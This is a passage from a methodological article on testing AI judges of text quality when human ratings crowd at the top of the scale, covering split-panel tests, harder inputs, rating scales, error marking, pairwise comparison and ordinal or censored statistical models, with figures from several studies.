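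*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) had five AI judges and three people rate the same answers to questions about culture. On task quality, the average correlation between a judge and a person was 0.418, or 88% of the 0.474 between two people. On two more subjective qualities, it was 0.207 and 0.239, or 58% and 66% of the human level, which implies a correlation of about 0.36 between two people. From task quality to the subjective qualities, agreement between people fell by about a quarter, while the judges' agreement with people fell by roughly half. The lower agreement between people therefore explains only part of the judges' drop.

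The human comparison has to be fair, and *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily it can favour the judge. Six people rated how well 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to changes in code, explained the reason for the change. On the half of the messages where ratings differed by at least two points, GPT-4's alpha with the median human rating was 0.63, while alpha among the people was only 0.40. Only GPT-4 was compared with a median, which favoured it. Comparing each person with the median of the other five raised the human alpha to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was not significant.

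Sorting items by human disagreement gives the judge a second false advantage. An item counts as disputed because these particular raters disagreed on it, so their agreement there has to be low, while the judge's scores played no part in the selection. He and colleagues showed this on summaries of computer code by putting a person in the judge's place and using the other two raters' disagreement to pick the disputed items. On how fully a summary covered the code, that person appeared to beat the other raters by 0.48 on Java and 0.39 on Python, compared with GPT-4-turbo's smaller leads of 0.26 and 0.30 in the same test. For the commit messages, they used three raters to pick the disputed items and the other three to measure agreement, which left GPT-4 ahead by only 0.03.

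Splitting the raters also works for pairs of good outputs. Zhang and colleagues divided each caption's ratings into two random halves, used the first half to decide which of two captions was better, and checked how often the metric and the second half agreed with that decision. If the second half agrees little more often than chance, the ratings contain too little information to assess a judge. If it agrees clearly more often than the judge does, people can see differences that the judge misses.

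Like a single rater, the second half isn't an upper bound. Suppose each half finds the truly better output with probability a, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, with probability h = a² + (1 − a)². Solving for a gives

a = (1 + √(2h − 1)) / 2

If the halves agree on 60% of pairs, a is 0.72, so a perfect judge would match the first half about 72% of the time. A judge that matches it 60% of the time does as well as the other half of the panel but could still improve.

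### A procedure for testing on good outputs

The test needs several good outputs for each prompt, preferably from the systems the judge will choose between, and at least four ratings of each output.

1. Remove gross failures, defined in advance, and report the judge's results on them separately.
2. Form pairs only from outputs for the same prompt.
3. Split each output's ratings at random into two halves and average each half.
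4. Sort the pairs into bins by the gap between the two outputs in the first half. Report how many pairs have no gap, and leave them out of the accuracy figures.
5. In each bin, count how often the judge and the second half choose the output that the first half rated higher, with half credit for a tie. Report the judge's tie rate too.
6. Repeat the split about 20 times, swapping the halves each time, and average the results.
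7. Calculate intervals by resampling whole prompts, because pairs from the same prompt share outputs.

The number of informative pairs in each bin matters as much as the accuracy. Polaris has more than 26,000 ratings, but only 539 pairs of captions for the same image have different human scores and enough ratings to split. With so few pairs, this test could not separate any two of the eight best metrics. Even if the pairs were independent, an accuracy of 70% would have a margin of error of about four points either way.

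Here is a made-up result for 300 prompts with four good answers each, rated from 1 to 5 by six people. Each half of the raters gives three ratings per answer, so the gaps between average ratings are multiples of a third of a point.

| Gap in the first half | Pairs | Second half agrees | Judge agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 620 | not applicable | not applicable |
| 0.33 | 640 | 54% | 53% |
| 0.67 or 1 | 420 | 68% | 57% |
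| More than 1 | 120 | 90% | 88% |

Over all 1,180 informative pairs, the judge agrees with the first half 58% of the time and the second half agrees with it 63% of the time, which makes the judge look only slightly worse than people. But the difference depends on the size of the gap. At a gap of 0.33, people barely reproduce their own order, so the judge's 53% is weak evidence of its quality. At gaps of 0.67 to 1, people see a difference that the judge mostly misses, and a better prompt or a different judge might help. Above 1 point, the judge does about as well as people, though this bin has only 120 pairs.

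## Collecting ratings that still separate good outputs

When most human ratings are at the top of the scale, a developer can collect new ratings on harder inputs, change the scale, have raters mark errors or compare outputs side by side, train the raters better, or use more raters per output. Each option costs money, and none helps if the outputs are equally good for their purpose.

### Deciding which ties to keep

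Suppose a shop uses a model to write delivery notices, and raters give nearly all of them a 5 because they state the date and address clearly. The shop doesn't need a judge that predicts which wording people might prefer. It should keep the ties and check that the judge reproduces them and catches the occasional wrong date. Small differences matter more if the judge will pick the best of several drafts or supply the scores for training a model.

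To test quickly whether people see any difference between tied outputs, a developer can have two people pick the better output in each of 200 tied pairs, with the order randomised. If they see no difference, they will agree about half the time. Agreement of 65% would have a 95% interval of roughly 58% to 71%, which is clear evidence of a shared preference. The developer still has to read some of the pairs, because people may be responding to something irrelevant, such as length.

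The test is cheap if crowdworkers can do it. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, each rater received $2.50 for a session that produced six usable sets of ratings, which works out to about 42 cents per response. At that rate, 400 choices would cost about $170.

### Harder inputs

The organisers of the 2025 WMT translation contest made their test harder by using more complex source texts and whole documents of several paragraphs, as Kocmi (2025) reports in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*.

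An easier option is to pick the hardest inputs from an existing set. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) does this with texts from the 2024 contest and judges the selection by how far the average human score falls and by what share of translations still get 100 out of 100. The share of perfect scores is a better measure of saturation, because a few very bad translations can lower the average while the rest stay tied at the top.

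A developer should not choose inputs by the scores of the judge under test, since that would over-represent the judge's mistakes. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) deals with a similar problem. It rewrites texts to raise their difficulty as predicted by a neural network, so the network's predictions can't show that the rewriting worked. Three translation systems therefore translate the new texts, and other metrics and people assess the translations.

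Artificially hard inputs may not resemble real ones. In *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* (2025), the hardest texts were those a model wrote from scratch. Professional translators scored about as badly on the generated texts as Gemini 2.5 did, and the paper warns that the hardest ones may be too contrived for some uses. Experts can write realistic hard inputs, but hiring them is expensive. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) paid about $600 for each research-level mathematics problem, including up to two variants and reference solutions.

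Harder inputs also produce more failures, which can spread out the ratings without separating the good outputs. The developer should repeat the inspection after removing severe failures, and report results on hard and ordinary inputs separately.

### A different scale

Ratings can still cluster at the top of a scale when the top ratings have stricter definitions. Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*, designed a five-point scale, XSTS, partly to separate very good translations. A 4 requires the same meaning but allows differences in things like style or emphasis, while a 5 requires an exact match in style as well. Translations from English into Hindi averaged 4.95. With whole-number ratings, at most about one translation in 20 can have scored below 5.

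The same study shows that raters can agree well on a scale that separates outputs poorly. For translations into English, agreement was highest (a kappa of 0.54) when people compared each translation with an English reference, but those ratings hardly separated human translations, the better machine system's and the worse one's. When bilingual raters compared translations with the source text on an XSTS scale, kappa was only 0.43, but the ratings separated all three.

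This distinction matters for interpreting a study of scales for AI judges. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six AI judges rate 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which takes account of the level and spread of the scores as well as their order. For two sets of scores it is approximately

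ICC = 2 × covariance / (human variance + judge variance + squared difference in averages)

| Scale | ICC, all benchmarks | ICC, SummEval | Average gap, SummEval (share of scale) | ICC, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.582 | 10.0% | 0.517 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.463 | 12.0% | 0.570 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.567 | 9.7% | 0.470 |

Agreement was strongest on the 0–5 scale overall, but on the 0–10 scale for MT-Bench and the 0–100 scale for STS-B, a sentence similarity benchmark. With only 25 items, the 95% interval for an ICC of 0.58 runs from roughly 0.24 to 0.79, so the differences within a benchmark may be due to chance.

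Agreement can be higher on a 0–5 scale even if that scale separates good outputs no better. Suppose a judge ranks outputs exactly as people do, with the same standard deviation of 0.5, but scores everything one point lower. Its ICC is 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.33. Another scale could raise the ICC just by bringing the averages closer together. But close averages do not guarantee a high ICC. On SummEval, the judges' average score on the 0–5 scale was within half a point of the human average, yet the ICC was only 0.58. When human ratings are bunched, even a judge that gives every output the same score can stay that close.

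Raters could also use fractions on every scale, so a 4.7 was possible on 0–5. The study therefore compares ranges, and its results may not apply to scales that allow only whole numbers. The reliability of the human ratings is more relevant to separation. For the panel of 12, it was 0.957 on 0–5, 0.941 on 0–10 and 0.953 on 0–100, which implies about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 for a single rater. This slightly favours 0–5 too, but the figures cover all six benchmarks and partly reflect easy distinctions, such as between toxic and harmless statements. A developer choosing a scale should test the candidates on good outputs alone and check which one gives differences that a second panel reproduces.

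### Marking errors

Error marking gives all error-free translations the same score, and these ties become more common as systems improve. If errors occur independently, at an average of m per translation, the share of translations with no errors is e^(−m), and the share of pairs in which both translations have no errors is e^(−2m).

| Average errors per translation | Error-free translations | Pairs with no errors in either |
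|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 37% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 82% |

In practice, errors tend to cluster in difficult texts, which leaves more translations without any than if errors were spread evenly. Having annotators mark longer passages reduces the ties. If each sentence has 0.1 errors on average, a five-sentence passage has 0.5, and the share of pairs tied at zero falls from 82% to 37%. But each score then takes longer to produce and no longer shows which sentence was better.

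WMT used Error Span Annotation for most language pairs in 2025. Annotators choose the score themselves, so they can in principle give different scores to error-free translations. But an annotator who has found nothing wrong has little reason to give less than 100, so many translations can still get perfect scores.

### Comparing outputs side by side

A rater who sees two outputs together can prefer one without having to express the difference on a scale. With two systems, this also requires fewer judgments, since 100 inputs need 100 comparisons instead of 200 ratings. But with n systems, each input has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten systems and 100 inputs need 4,500 comparisons instead of 1,000 ratings. Licht and colleagues say WMT replaced rankings with direct scores because of this growth.

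A developer can reduce the number of comparisons by having raters score every output first and then compare only those that tied for the top score. The scores are still needed because an output can win a comparison without being good. Raters also need a "no difference" option when they compare outputs, for the reasons given in the discussion of preference data.

### Better-trained raters and more of them

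Training can help raters notice errors and apply the scale consistently. Licht and colleagues hired and trained professional translators with at least three years' experience, but some were still more lenient than others. To measure the difference, the researchers had everyone rate the same 1,000 pairs of English sentences, for which earlier raters had agreed on a score. If a group's average on these pairs was 0.2 too high, they subtracted 0.2 from its other ratings. The correction lowered the English–Hindi average from 4.95 to 4.66 and moved it from first to fourth among 14 languages.

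The correction makes averages more comparable across groups of raters, but it doesn't break ties. If two Hindi translations both received a 5, both scores would become 4.71.

Adding raters can break a tie between two outputs if a larger share of people would give one of them the top rating. For example, 95% of raters might give output X a 5 and 80% might give output Y a 5, with the rest giving a 4.

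| Raters per output | X has the higher average | Tie | Y has the higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 77% | 4% |
| 3 | 43% | 49% | 8% |
| 10 | 76% | 17% | 7% |

If 90% of raters would give each output a 5, extra raters would also break ties, but the resulting order would be random. A falling tie rate therefore shows that more raters are helping only if the reliability of the averages also rises. In the study by Li and colleagues, the 12 raters' averages on SummEval had a reliability of 0.93 on the 0–5 scale, which implies about 0.53 for one rater and 0.77 for three.

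### When the judge's own scores crowd at the top

New human labels won't help much if the judge gives nearly everything the same score. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 AI judges score responses to 5,000 prompts on a 10-point scale. Each prompt had two responses, which the judges scored separately, and GPT-4 had preferred one of them. The judges often scored the preferred responses above 8 and the rejected ones only slightly lower.

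The paper reports how often each judge scored the preferred response higher than the other, and how often the judge scored it at least as high. The difference between these rates is the tie rate. In the last column, each tie counts as half right.

| Judge | Scale | Right | Tied | Wrong | Right, with ties split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% | 71.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% | 74.8% |
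| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% | 51.4% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% | 51.2% |
| Average of all 12 | 1–5 | 33.8% | 53.2% | 13.0% | 60.4% |
| Average of all 12 | 1–10 | 43.2% | 35.6% | 21.2% | 61.0% |

The 10-point scale reduced ties by about a third but hardly improved the judges' ability to identify the preferred response. Llama broke most of its former ties correctly, while InternLM did no better than chance.

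Girrbach and colleagues then replaced the written rating with three kinds of score based on the model's internals. The first is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. The second is the probability the model assigns to "yes" when asked whether the response is good. The third comes from a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations to predict which responses are better.

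Weighted averages worked best for several of the stronger judges. Compared with ratings from 1 to 10 with ties broken at random, they raised accuracy across ten sets of preferences from 76% to 80% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 78% to 82% for Selene-1, a model trained as a judge. But they lowered Qwen3 14B's accuracy from 74% to 64%, and they failed completely with Prometheus, another specialised judge, because it did not follow the prompt. Probes raised Qwen3's accuracy to 78% and Prometheus's from 66% to 73%. The "yes" probabilities were mostly near 0 or 1, which is another form of crowding.

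Many of these preferences came from GPT-4. On MT-Bench's human preferences, weighted averages raised the accuracy of Phi-4, Llama and Selene from 65% to only 67% or 68%. Girrbach and colleagues say a developer can solve the calibration problem by rescaling the weighted scores to fill any range. Rescaling spreads the scores out, but it doesn't change their order or add information.

Scores bunched near the top of a scale can still rank outputs fairly well. Son and colleagues had judges grade solutions to their mathematics problems from 1 to 10, with 64 runs per solution. Each problem had one expert solution and nine written by AI, of which four were correct and five incorrect. Qwen3-235B's scores bunched near 10, while those from two GPT-OSS models spread across the scale.

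| Judge | Correct solution scored above wrong one (AUC) | Top choice correct | Correct solutions in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (crowded) | 69.5% | 62.6% | 80.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (spread out) | 71.4% | 67.2% | 76.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (spread out) | 69.0% | 72.1% | 72.1% |

Qwen was best at getting correct solutions into the top five but worst at choosing a single winner. Son and colleagues attribute this to overconfident scoring, which weakens fine-grained ranking. Repeated runs probably reduced this problem, because a solution that gets a 10 in 60 of 64 runs can still rank above one that gets a 10 in 50. For the GPT-OSS judges, switching to a 0–7 scale or a correct-or-incorrect verdict hardly changed the ranking once the researchers had averaged 64 runs (Spearman correlations of 0.91 to 0.96).

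Son and colleagues replace ratings by showing a solution to a model as an example and measuring how often the model then solves related problems with known answers. This raised GPT-OSS-120B's AUC from 71% to 80%, but on easier contest problems it lowered GPT-OSS-20B's AUC from 69% to 64%. The model often solved the related problems whichever solution it had seen, so this method has a ceiling effect too.

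### Sampling for spread

A developer can make labels look less saturated by choosing outputs that the judge scored low, medium and high. This also widens the range of scores and so inflates the correlation, as in the psychometric study, which drew responses from each third of the judges' scores.

The effect depends on how the developer defines the thirds. If each third contains the same number of outputs, drawing equally from them roughly preserves the original mix. If each third covers an equal range of the scale, rare low scores become much more common in the sample. Tied scores can also make the thirds unequal in size. By the range-restriction formula, doubling the standard deviation of the judge's scores would raise a correlation from 0.40 to 0.66 without any change in the judge.

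Such a sample helps the developer find a judge's mistakes across the scale. To estimate agreement in ordinary use, the developer has to reweight the labels, as with enriched safety samples, or also label a random sample. Removing top-rated outputs doesn't solve the problem either. Girrbach and colleagues did this for one dataset, UltraFeedback, because its ratings were skewed towards the maximum, but the resulting correlation can't measure how well a judge ranks the best responses.

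### What ordinal and censored models assume

If collecting new labels is impossible, a statistical model can use the existing ratings to estimate how far apart two systems are. An ordinal model assumes that each output's quality lies on a hidden scale, which cut points divide into ratings. It doesn't assume that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. The Tobit model, the censored model described earlier, treats ratings below the top as exact measurements.

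Suppose system A receives 90 fives and 10 fours, and system B receives 80 fives and 20 fours. If hidden quality follows a normal curve, the cut point between 4 and 5 is 1.28 standard deviations below A's average and 0.84 below B's. The ordinal model therefore puts the systems 0.44 standard deviations apart. The Tobit results depend on whether the two systems have the same spread of quality.

| Method | A | B | Difference |
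|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 4.9 | 4.8 | 0.1 points |
| Tobit, same spread for both | 7.0 | 6.3 | 0.7 points |
| Tobit, separate spreads | 7.3 | 6.2 | 1.1 points |

Both Tobit versions estimate an average quality well above 5, where there are no ratings, by extending a normal curve from the 30 ratings of 4. If the best outputs are all about equally good, the curve has the wrong shape and the estimated gap is too large.

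The ordinal model has a similar weakness. The counts fit equally well if A and B have the same average quality but B's quality varies about 1.5 times as much. A developer might choose A if it is better on average, but look into why B is inconsistent if the averages are the same. With only two ratings in use, no amount of extra data of the same kind can distinguish between the two cases.
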